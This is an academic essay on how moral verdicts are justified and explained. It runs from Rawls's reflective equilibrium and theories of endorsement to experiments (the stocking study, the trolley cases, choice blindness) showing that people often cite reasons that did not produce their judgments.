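Rawls counts a single judgment as rational if a justifiable principle could have been its ground, or if it expresses the preference that such a principle would yield. On the second alternative, someone who chose A because they share a surname with A would have made a rational judgment, provided that a justifiable principle favours A. On his account, someone asked to justify a decision should show that the principles yield it, then that the principles pass the tests, and finally, if pressed further, say something about competent judges. They never have to report how they reached the decision. Rawls's test therefore assesses something like propositional justification, and Miss Not would pass the corresponding test for beliefs.

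The principles that Rawls offers for this purpose don't obviously favour the respondent. He ranks claims to a good by how much each claimant needs it. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, he would choose between them by an impartial method such as drawing the highest card. Under these principles, the hospital would draw cards if A and B needed the kidney equally, but would give it to A if A's longer expected life made A's need greater. So whether the principles justify the respondent's verdict depends on what we count as need.

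### The comparison with grammar

English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, though few could state a rule about the order of adjectives. Linguists use "grammar" to mean the "rules or operations" that let a speaker unconsciously produce and understand a limitless range of sentences (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008). In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice to describing this ability. He expected the correct principles to go well beyond the rules people cite in everyday life, just as a linguist's principles go beyond what speakers learn at school.

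But the comparison can be read in two ways. A foreign student who consciously applies the rule "size before colour" and a native speaker will both say "a big red ball". The student says it because of the rule. The native speaker's mind may work differently and give the same results, but his phrase is still correct by the rule. On the first reading, moral principles relate to people's judgments as the rule relates to the native speaker's phrase. They can fit the judgments and be used to check them without having produced them, as in the 1951 article. On the second, they are like the grammar that Hauser and colleagues describe, and are also a claim about what goes on in people's minds.

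John Mikhail, the legal scholar who has developed the comparison furthest, treats moral principles as a hypothesis about what the mind computes when it turns the description of a case into a verdict. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (2011), he argues that Rawls meant something similar in 1971, citing Rawls's repeated statements that a theory of justice describes a capacity of the human mind. If principles are a hypothesis of this kind, a set of them could match every verdict and still be false, because people's minds use different ones. Evidence about how children acquire a sense of justice, for instance, would bear on which set is right.

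Mikhail has a good case about what Rawls was trying to describe. Rawls did call the theory of justice a theory of the moral sentiments, though his 1951 article had sharply separated explication from psychology. But his official formula in 1971 is still conditional, since it defines the principles as ones that would lead us to our judgments *if* we applied them conscientiously. A person can satisfy that condition without having any such principles in her head. The conditional claim is therefore enough for using the principles to justify verdicts, but explaining verdicts, as Mikhail wants to do, requires a stronger claim.

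Grammar is also an imperfect guide to justification. Native speakers' considered reactions more or less settle what is grammatical in their language, and nobody expects a linguist's theory to change them much. Rawls observes that in ethics we may want to change our judgments once we see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit those judgments perfectly. He contrasts this with astronomy, where we can't change the planets' orbits to fit a theory we like better than the accurate one.

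### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls introduced reflective equilibrium to allow for such changes. By 1971 he had relaxed the conditions on considered judgments, requiring only that they be made under favourable conditions, without fear, hesitation or a personal stake. He thought even these would contain distortions. When a person sees an attractive account of her sense of justice, she may give up judgments that don't fit it, especially if she can explain where she went wrong. She may also keep the judgments and reject the account. Strictly speaking, as Mikhail insists, "reflective equilibrium" names the state in which her principles and judgments agree, not the process of revision.

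Mikhail also notices that Rawls explains the term in two ways. In one passage, Rawls tries to justify his "original position", an imaginary situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they are in it, what talents they have or what they want from life. The theorist adjusts either her description of this situation or her own considered judgments until the principles these people would choose match her judgments. She may hold some convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, so firmly that she rejects an otherwise plausible description that conflicts with them. In the other passage, Rawls asks which principles best describe a person's sense of justice. He seems to shift from justifying principles to describing people.

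Mikhail thinks the conflict is only apparent, because the principles that describe people's sense of justice could also be the ones rational people would choose. He points to Nelson Goodman, from whom Rawls took part of the idea. Goodman had argued that philosophers draw too sharp a line between justifying inductive reasoning and describing how people ordinarily do it. But on Mikhail's reading, Rawls also requires that moral principles be ones rational people would choose, and neither induction nor linguistics has such a requirement. An accurate description of the respondent's moral sense would therefore not by itself justify her verdict, even for a philosopher who thinks description and justification can coincide.

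How much a person revises her judgments depends on which principles and arguments she considers. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she considers only principles that more or less match her existing judgments, and corrects a few irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers every plausible alternative, with the philosophical arguments for each, and her sense of justice may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should be concerned with the wide kind, though he doubted anyone could fully reach it.

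Norman Daniels defines a narrow equilibrium more formally as a pair of (a) the considered judgments a person accepts at a given time and (b) principles that concisely systematise them. A wide equilibrium adds (c) the background theories on which the winning arguments for (b) rely, with all three adjusted to be compatible. Mikhail accepts these definitions as far as they go, but objects that Daniels then declares wide equilibrium to have nothing to do with psychology, which Rawls never did. The disagreement is substantive. If the respondent reaches a wide equilibrium, her new principle becomes part of her psychology, but it may reveal very little about the psychology that led her to choose A.

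### Korsgaard, Smith and Williams on endorsement

Reflective equilibrium describes a fit between principles and judgments. Some philosophers have gone further and tried to explain what reasons are in terms of what a person would endorse. Their accounts are mostly about reasons for action, so applying them to the kidney verdict stretches them somewhat.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. The respondent, who feels drawn to the younger patient, can ask whether that is a reason to choose A. According to Korsgaard, it is a reason if the impulse survives reflection, because surviving reflection is what makes an impulse a reason. The respondent has to ask whether she could make acting on the impulse her law and still be consistent with the identities she values herself under,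 such as parent, doctor or, most fundamentally, human being. Korsgaard also separates explaining a moral motive from justifying it to the person who has it. Someone who learned that her sympathy for the young was an instinct that helped the species survive could accept the explanation and still wonder whether to follow the instinct.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that what a person has reason to do is what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual situation. This imaginary adviser has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires coherent by something like the search for reflective equilibrium. Smith later used an example to show why the person should follow the adviser's advice rather than copy what the adviser would do. A man has just lost a humiliating game of squash. If he were fully rational, he would walk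 over and shake his opponent's hand. As he actually is, he would hit his opponent in the face with the racket if he got that close, so a fully rational version of him would want him to stay away.

Williams thinks a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. These motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional dispositions as well as desires. Deliberation can correct factual mistakes or help the person vividly imagine an outcome, but Williams does not assume that it would give everyone decent motives. If a man is cruel to his wife, and no sound deliberation from his present motivations would lead him to treat her better, Williams would call him brutal but would not say that he has a reason to change.

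That restriction seems more natural for actions than for verdicts. What the respondent cares about may well affect what she has reason to do with her Saturday, but it does not seem to affect whether A should get the kidney. It would be odd if B had a better claim than A just because a different person filled in the questionnaire.

### When reflection changes the person

Suppose the respondent spends her free afternoon on a dialysis ward and comes away thinking that it is wrong to rank patients at all, and that everyone who needs a kidney should have an equal chance of getting one. She now endorses a principle that doesn't yield her original verdict. It is unclear whether this principle was ever hers or belongs only to the person she became on the ward. This worry grows the more we idealise her, because a version of her who knew every relevant fact might have little in common with her.

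Smith's squash player example helps with part of this by showing that an adviser can be very different from the person she advises and still take that person's weaknesses into account. It is less clear why the respondent should defer to an adviser with different *values*. Smith would answer that the adviser reached those values by correcting the respondent's own beliefs and desires, and so has an authority that an outsider lacks. Korsgaard can similarly say that anyone who asks whether her verdict is right has already submitted it to reflection, so any resulting change of mind is her own doing. This is convincing if the patients on the ward gave her reasons, but much less so if they merely exhausted her.

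Williams can stay closer to the actual person, since every route must start from motivations she has now. But he admitted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and the afternoon on the ward could be either. Rawls openly accepted the change in his description of wide equilibrium. That is sensible if we want to know which principles to live by, but narrow equilibrium is a better guide to what the respondent already valued when she chose A.

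Epistemologists face a related problem with ideal thinkers. On one account, a person has justification to believe roughly whatever an ideally rational version of her would believe. *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* notes that this fits badly with the widely accepted claim that a justified belief requires propositional justification, because the two together imply that some plausible attitudes are unjustified. Someone who can't follow a proof may sensibly be only fairly confident of a theorem, although an ideal reasoner would be certain of it. Similarly, the respondent may sensibly be unsure between two patients when her ideal adviser would not be.

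### When the order matters

The other objection is that people may end up with different principles because they started from different judgments or took the cases in a different order. The respondent might first consider a 25-year-old who would gain one year of life from a kidney and a 50-year-old who would gain twenty. She is sure the 50-year-old should get it, and adopts the principle of maximising years gained. Then she considers a disabled man of 30 who would gain fifteen years, because his disability shortens his life, and a healthy woman of 45 who would gain twenty. Her principle favours the woman. This bothers her, but she thinks of how the kidney would have been wasted on the 25-year-old and accepts the result.

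Suppose instead that she considers the disabled man first. She thinks it unfair to pass him over because of his disability, and adopts the principle that the kidney should go to whoever has had the fewest years of life so far. When she comes to the 25-year-old who would gain a single year, she finds the result wasteful but accepts it for the sake of fairness. In both orders, her principles and judgments end up agreeing. Under both principles A gets the kidney over B, so her original verdict doesn't change, but the reason she endorses for it depends on which pair of patients she happened to think about first. In this second order, that reason is A's youth, which is also what moved her in the first place. Experiments would have to show how often real people are like this.

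Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium is unique, and whether a person's initial judgments or the course of her reflection might affect the equilibrium she reaches, but he declined to speculate. Wide equilibrium offers some protection against this, because a person who considers every rival principle can go back and compare the two orders of reflection. But she still has to give up one of two firm convictions, and her earlier choices may have changed how firm they are. A more cautious reply is that she endorses only what she would accept in most orders. In this example, she would endorse the verdict for A but not a principle.

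Smith makes the much bolder claim that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If they would not, he thinks, there are no normative reasons at all. Korsgaard relies on principles that everyone is committed to just by deliberating. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024), she regards the principles of practical reason as constitutive of rational agency, so no one's starting point can exempt them from these principles. Even if Korsgaard is right, principles that general may not settle which of two patients should get a kidney.

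Williams accepts that people with different motivations have different reasons. The respondent's case is more awkward for him than a disagreement between two people, because she has the same motivations in both orders. If there is a sound route to each principle, his condition rules out neither. She might have a reason to adopt each, as people often have conflicting reasons, but she can't apply both to the disabled man.

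### Endorsing a principle and being right about it

In a 1975 essay that Mikhail quotes, Rawls describes the moral theorist as an observer who investigates which principles people would accept after considering the alternatives. He warns that a theorist who studies herself must keep this role separate from applying her own moral views. As an observer, the respondent could predict that she would come to endorse maximising years of life, just as she could predict that she would pick up a belief from bad company. But if she says that the years *justify* choosing A, she is making a claim about the patients and the kidney, and she could be wrong about it.

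Korsgaard, Smith and Williams can all agree that what a person would accept after an afternoon's thought may not be a good reason, because she may reason badly or lack information. They disagree with other philosophers about whether a distinction between what she would accept and what is a good reason would remain if she made no such errors. Realists about reasons, prominently Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, think it would. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain that realists take facts about what we have reason to do to be prior to and independent of our deliberations. On this view, a perfect adviser would endorse maximising years of life because it is a good principle, and her endorsement would be excellent evidence that the principle is good but would not make it good.

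Korsgaard denies that there are such independent facts for deliberation to discover. Smith is harder to classify. Wallace and Kiesewetter call him a realist who thinks normative truths are ultimately truths that science could in principle study. But on his analysis, having a reason just is a matter of what one's fully rational self would want, so ideal endorsement and justification cannot diverge. Williams gives only a necessary condition for something to be a reason for someone, which is that she could reach it by sound deliberation. If she could not, we may still criticise her in other terms.

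The best argument for the gap is that people can reflect carefully and still endorse terrible things. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave Korsgaard the example of a mafioso who reflects carefully on his life and endorses a code of strength and honour that requires him to do something hideous. Korsgaard replied that the mafioso's obligation is in a sense real, but that if he kept asking why his code mattered, he would find that it depended on the value of his own humanity. That would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and so to leaving the Mafia. Whether he would find this depends on what reflection requires. If it requires only consistency and true beliefs about ordinary facts, it is hard to see why a mafioso couldn't meet the standard and keep his code. If it also requires him to see the value of other people, he fails, but then realists will suspect that the standard already assumes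 the right answer.

The disagreement affects whether a principle can justify a verdict it did not produce. Suppose no amount of sound reflection would lead the respondent to care how many years a kidney adds. A realist can still hold that the thirty years justify giving it to A. Korsgaard and Williams would have to deny that the years give *her* a reason to favour A. Smith thinks reasons are the same for everyone, so he would have to deny that the years give anyone such a reason.

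## Experiments that compare what moves judgments with the reasons people cite

Even if we knew which principle justified giving the kidney to patient A, we would not know what moves people to choose A, or whether they can tell us. To investigate this, psychologists change only one feature of a case and measure how much people's verdicts change. Then they ask people for their reasons and check whether anyone mentions that feature.

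Suppose researchers give the hospital file to 400 people, randomly assigning 200 to read that A is 31 and 200 to read that A is 58. Both versions say that A will gain thirty years, so that only A's age differs. If 160 people in the first group choose A and 120 in the second group do, the difference is 20 percentage points. Sampling error aside, this is the average effect of A's age on the verdict.

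The experiment does not identify which people A's age affected. If youth never counts against A, about 120 of the 160 people who chose the younger A would have chosen A at 58 too. When one of the 160 says that she chose A for the sake of A's children, she may be one of those 120, and she may be right about her reason. The result also doesn't establish whether age is a good reason, since an irrelevant detail such as a patient's surname might also shift verdicts by 20 points.

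### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this approach to argue that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgments. In their best-known study, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

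Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident while trying to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why it occurred, but suggested that shoppers may put off choosing until they have seen everything.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to bring a certain answer to mind later. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such cues raised the share of students who gave the target answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

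When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. They estimated how many students each word pair had influenced by comparing students who had seen it with students who had not, then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from zero for some target words to 244% for others, where many more students reported an influence than the pair had probably influenced. But these are estimates for groups, and some students could be right about themselves even if the group as a whole reported too many influences.

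People also cited factors that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

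### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson explained both kinds of error in the same way. On their account, someone who tells us why she did something is judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, using theories she has mostly picked up from her culture, rather than reporting a process she observed in herself. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer may well be true, but if so, it is because his theory happened to fit the case.

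This account predicts that outsiders with the same theories will explain people's judgments as well as those people do themselves. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each of the five factors had influenced each judgment. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how each factor would influence the judgments.

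For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the real effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. The readers and outsiders agreed closely on all four judgments, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99.

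Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This sensible standard applies to moral judgments too. If the kidney respondent says that she chose A because A has children, and most strangers would have guessed the same, her answer may contain no private information. However, the Bellows experiment is weaker evidence about individuals than its high correlations suggest, because each correlation compares group averages for only five factors. If the spilled coffee made some readers like the applicant less and others like the applicant more, and every reader knew her own reaction, averaging would hide both the reactions and the readers' knowledge of them.

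### What the questions asked for

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which factors would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a factor they varied might have been only one of several causes, so participants could have been right to say that something else mattered more. They also left open that people might sometimes report such influences accurately, for instance with coaching or if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

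Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that demand characteristics undermine the evidence. These are cues that suggest to participants how the experimenter expects them to behave. They also thought the comparison with outsiders was confounded. A shopper asked why one pair of stockings is the best will naturally assume that the interviewer wants to hear about the stockings. "It was on the right" would be an odd answer even if she suspected it was true. This doesn't explain why nearly everyone denied the effect when asked about position directly, but by then they had already given another reason and may have wanted to stand by it.

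*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more philosophical objection. It argues that people who draw sceptical conclusions from the stocking study confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. On this view, introspection is supposed to tell us about the process, so the sceptics are testing the wrong kind of knowledge. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics, that the last pair seemed the sheerest and that she chose it for that reason, but have no idea why it seemed the sheerest. She would then be like Sandis's Professor Moody, who marks down an essay because he finds a reference pedestrian, but finds it pedestrian only because of his mood.

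This defence works only if the last pair seemed sheerer to her before anyone asked, and the study provides no evidence about whether it did. The defence is also less convincing for the word pairs. Nothing really counts in favour of saying "Tide" when someone asks for the name of a detergent, so a student asked why she said it can hardly report a consideration she weighed. The question is more or less about causes, and the students seemed to miss an important one.

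Some of the other studies have a simpler problem. A student who read the Updike scene with the crib passage never read it without the passage, so to say how much the passage added, she would have to compare her reaction with one she never had. She understandably fell back on a theory about what makes a scene moving. Her mistake doesn't show that she was wrong about what moved her in the scene she did read.

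Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies but no experimental research programme was continuing its work. They studied the question through choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they did not get what they chose. Moral psychologists continued to vary one factor at a time, but some also showed participants both versions of a case when asking for reasons, so participants could compare them.

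### Three principles of harm

In the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, researchers studied people's moral development mainly through the justifications they gave, and assumed that people judged by the principles they cited. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this assumption for three principles:

- The action principle: causing a harm by doing something is worse than causing an equal harm by failing to act.
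- The intention principle: a harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than an equal harm that she merely foresees as a side effect.
- The contact principle: harming a person by touching him is worse than doing him equal harm without touching him.

They used "principle" to mean only a factor that consistently changes people's verdicts when researchers vary it, and they made no assumption about how it works in the mind. So in the first part of their study they looked for explanatory reasons, which left open whether anyone consciously accepts the corresponding general statement.

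They wrote 18 pairs of cases, six for each principle, with the two cases in a pair differing in one respect only. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar and saves five people further down the track. Three other cases each change one thing about this story:

- Jeff *doesn't* pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling, which tests the action principle.
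- Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his own hands, which tests the contact principle.
- Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track, away from the five. The lever also drops a man in front of it, but his death does nothing to save them. This tests the intention principle.

The participants were 332 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. They were 37 years old on average, most came from the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom, and a quarter had studied some moral philosophy. Each rated 30 test cases on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). They also rated two control cases in which someone could save five people without sacrificing anything, and Cushman and colleagues excluded anyone who thought it permissible to let the five die.

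The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. Many of the differences were small. Four of the six intention pairs differed by 0.3 points or less on the seven-point scale, while five of the six action pairs differed by at least 0.7.

Participants then saw up to five pairs again, side by side. A reminder showed which case they had rated more permissible, and they explained why. The researchers asked only about pairs that a participant had rated in line with the principle. They discarded 65 of the 591 answers, mostly because the participant had misunderstood something, and coded the other 526.

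An answer counted as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the two cases that could account for the ratings, and stated or implied that the ratings were based on it. It didn't have to be the difference the researchers had in mind, though in 95% of the sufficient answers it was. One of the researchers and a colleague coded the answers and agreed about sufficiency 89% of the time, and another of the researchers settled disagreements. An answer could fall under several headings.

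| Share of answers in which the participant ... | Action pairs | Intention pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| offered a principle that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| was unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| claimed to have made a slip, or assumed facts that were not in the case | 10% | 29% | 32% |

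The coders agreed less reliably about which principles failed to fit the ratings, so the percentages in that row are less certain, but the gap between action and intention is much too large for this to matter. The differences among the principles remained when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the gap in ratings, so the closeness of the two ratings does not alone explain why people struggled with the intention pairs.

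Fewer than a third of the answers about intention pairs were sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had consciously applied the intention principle a few minutes earlier. The 81% for action is more ambiguous. Someone who reads about Evan and Jeff side by side can easily see that one of them acts and the other doesn't, so a participant could notice this for the first time when asked to justify her ratings, and cite it even if she hadn't thought of it before. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

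Some of the explanations that appealed to slips or invented facts may have been true. If they were all true, they should have been equally common for every principle, but they followed 9% of the intention and contact pairs that participants rated and only 5% of the action pairs. The researchers concluded that participants had made some of them up because they could not otherwise explain their ratings.

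The contact pairs illustrate why a factor's effect on verdicts doesn't make it a good reason. Participants could often see that the cases differed in contact, but some then refused to defend that distinction. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but that this view was "hard to justify now". Contact was an explanatory reason for this participant's ratings, but not one the participant endorsed. By contrast, some philosophers have defended the intention principle at length, yet most participants whose ratings fitted it could not state it. The experiment does not show that these philosophers are wrong about the principle's merits, or that the participants who rejected contact were wrong to do so.

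A participant who gave a sufficient answer had said which difference her ratings followed, but she had not necessarily justified anything. The researchers did not ask the much harder question of why it should be worse to kill someone than to let him die.

### Double effect

The intention principle is a version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone for the sake of a greater good may be permissible if the harm is only a foreseen side effect and not a necessary means to that good. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people's verdicts follow this principle and whether people can state it. Mikhail, a coauthor, treats moral principles as hypotheses about what the mind computes.

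About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part through the Moral Sense Test website, most of them from English-speaking countries. Some read about Denise, a passenger on a runaway train who can turn it onto a side track, killing one person instead of five. Of these participants, 89% thought it was permissible for her to turn the train. Others read about Frank, who can save five people only by shoving a large man off a footbridge into the path of a train. Only 11% thought this was permissible. The principle of double effect would explain the difference, since Frank uses the man's death as a means and Denise does not. But Frank also touches his victim, and he creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one.

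The researchers therefore wrote two more cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means of saving others. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch to send a train onto a side track, away from five men. In Ned's case, a heavy man is standing on the side track, and the train will slow down because it hits him, which gives the five time to escape. In Oscar's case, a heavy object on the side track will slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. Fewer people thought it permissible to throw the switch in Ned's case (56%) than in Oscar's (72%). The difference appeared in all 16 subgroups large enough to test, including men and women, people with and without exposure to moral philosophy, and several religions, age groups and levels of education.

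These percentages come from the first dilemma each person judged, so different people judged Ned and Oscar. The 16-point gap is good evidence that the distinction between means and side effect influences verdicts, but the distinction could still make no difference to the verdicts of five people out of six.

The researchers examined how 597 people who had approved of Denise's choice and disapproved of Frank's explained the contrast. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any real difference between the cases. They excluded 267 answers that were blank or added an assumption, for example that a man's body cannot stop a train. Of the remaining 330 people, 30% gave a sufficient justification. The figure was 41% among those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the rest.

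The 30% is hard to interpret because so many answers were discarded. Hauser and colleagues suspected that people added assumptions because they could not account for their verdicts. If Hauser and colleagues were right about everyone whose answer they discarded, only about a sixth of the 597 could justify the contrast. But anyone who really doubted that the man's body would stop the train had a good explanation for disapproving of Frank's choice, and the more such people there were, the fewer failed to justify their verdicts.

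The evidence for Ned and Oscar is thinner. Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently, probably because the texts are so similar. So the researchers asked people who had judged one case to judge the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar's throwing the switch and disapproved of Ned's. The researchers set aside 45 of their explanations, and only three of the other 23 were sufficient. With so few answers, the true share of sufficient explanations was probably between 2% and 34%. Some of the 68 may also have become more permissive over those 20 weeks, and so had no principle to report.

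Some of the answers that failed the researchers' test may still have been accurate. In one common type, the person justified Denise's choice by saying that five lives outweigh one, and condemned Frank's by saying that killing is wrong. The coders counted this as insufficient if the person did nothing to reconcile the two statements, because Denise kills someone too. But the person may have correctly reported what she saw in favour of turning the train and what she saw against shoving the man. She couldn't explain why killing weighed so much more heavily with her in Frank's case. Perhaps the distinction between means and side effect affected how much weight she gave it, as Moody's mood did when he graded the essay. In that case the distinction was an explanatory reason that she missed, but she was right about her motivating reasons.

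This limits what we can conclude about self-knowledge. Explaining a difference between two verdicts is harder than giving a reason for either one, and a person who judged the cases 20 weeks apart may never have compared them. The results are still good evidence against the view that people reach these verdicts by consciously applying the principle of double effect, since someone who had done that could presumably have said so.

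### Learning what other people think

Factors outside the case can also influence a verdict. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how other people's opinions affect judgments about everyday disputes. They took 135 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had posted 54,827 verdicts on these stories.

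Each of the 2,159 participants judged two stories and said how confident they were. Some then learned how the Reddit users' judgments had split, some learned what share of the users on each side had sounded certain, and some learned both. A control group picked topic labels for the stories instead. Everyone then judged the stories again and could add an explanation.

The researchers called a judgment "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group, 10.6% when participants saw how certain each side was, 15.9% when they saw how the users had divided, and 12.1% when they saw both. Seeing other people's opinions also made some participants more confident in their original verdicts. The researchers randomly assigned what each participant saw, so these are causal effects, though again only average ones.

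Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, these participants had just looked at a display of the factor being studied. Even so, when they saw only how the Reddit users had divided, only 32% of explanations mentioned it. When they also saw how certain the users were, 29% mentioned the division. When participants saw only the users' certainty, 24% of explanations mentioned the certainty of users who agreed with the participant, and 17% mentioned the certainty of those who disagreed. Those figures fell to 10% and 5% when participants saw both displays.

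We cannot infer that the other two-thirds of explanations concealed or missed an influence. Most judgments had not changed, so most participants may have had no influence to report. Others mentioned the opinions only to dismiss them, like the participant who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." Explanations were optional, and participants gave usable ones for about 64% of judgments. To estimate how often people overlooked an influence, we would need to know what share of the people moved by the display failed to mention it. The people whose judgments weakened only approximate that group, since some of them would have had second thoughts anyway, as some of the control group did.

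A language model coded the explanations. It detected references to the displays fairly reliably, agreeing with expert labels 91–95% of the time in a sample of 150. It was less reliable at classifying the kind of reasoning people gave, with a macro F1 score of 0.69 out of 1 on 200 explanations. This score averages over the categories and penalises both missed and false labels. The model classified 60% of all explanations as appeals to moral conviction and 13% as going along with the crowd. These percentages are rough, and they include the control group, which had no crowd to follow.

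Chen and colleagues leave open whether other people's disagreement is a good reason to reconsider. Participants learned no new facts or arguments about the disputes. Someone who finds that most people disagree with her may sensibly wonder whether she has overlooked something, or she may merely dislike being in the minority. Her judgment counts as weakened in either case. One participant wrote that the almost even split had left them a little uncertain. The split is a reason to be less confident about whether the person in the story was in the wrong, but it provides no information about what the person did.

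## Experiments in which people defend judgments with reasons that did not produce them

Comparing groups can show that a word pair or a detail in a story influenced some people's answers, but not which of them gave a false reason. Other psychologists have tried to catch individuals confabulating. A person who confabulates gives a reason that played no part in producing her judgment, but she isn't lying, because she believes that it did.

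### Choice blindness

In the first experiment on choice blindness, participants looked at pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen face and asked them to explain the choice, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand them the other face. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some participants explained their choice by features that only the wrong face had. We can tell that these explanations are wrong without a control group, because a participant can't have chosen a woman for her earrings if she wasn't wearing any.

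Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a similar trick on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They approached people walking through a park, and 160 agreed to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, for example that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements about current controversies in Sweden, for example that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail ought to be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

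The questionnaire was two pages long and attached to a clipboard. The original statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered a second set with some of the meanings reversed. When participants folded this page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were unchanged, but some of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given an 8 to permitting it.

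The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of them were reversed. After each reading, the experimenter summed up the answer ("so you do agree that ...") to make sure the participant understood what the rating meant.

Participants noticed about a third of the reversed principles and half of the reversed statements about current issues as they read them. When they noticed one, they usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Hall and colleagues also counted a reversal as noticed if the participant later claimed to have felt that something was wrong, which brought the totals to 44% for principles and 50% for current issues. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal.

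Judging by their ratings, these people do seem to have had real opinions on the matter. The reversals they missed moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but even when the rating was 1 or 9, people missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

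Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and judged which position each speaker was defending. For 53% of the participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued against their original opinion at least once. The raters' estimates correlated 0.71 with the reversed answers and 0.59 with the unaltered ones, so people defended the reversed positions at least as recognisably as their own.

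These explanations are clearly confabulations. A participant who wanted to forbid surveillance, and who then explains that security matters more than privacy, is not telling us what led to her rating. Since she sounds just like someone explaining a genuine answer, we also can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is true. But our inability to recognise made-up reasons doesn't mean that people usually make them up.

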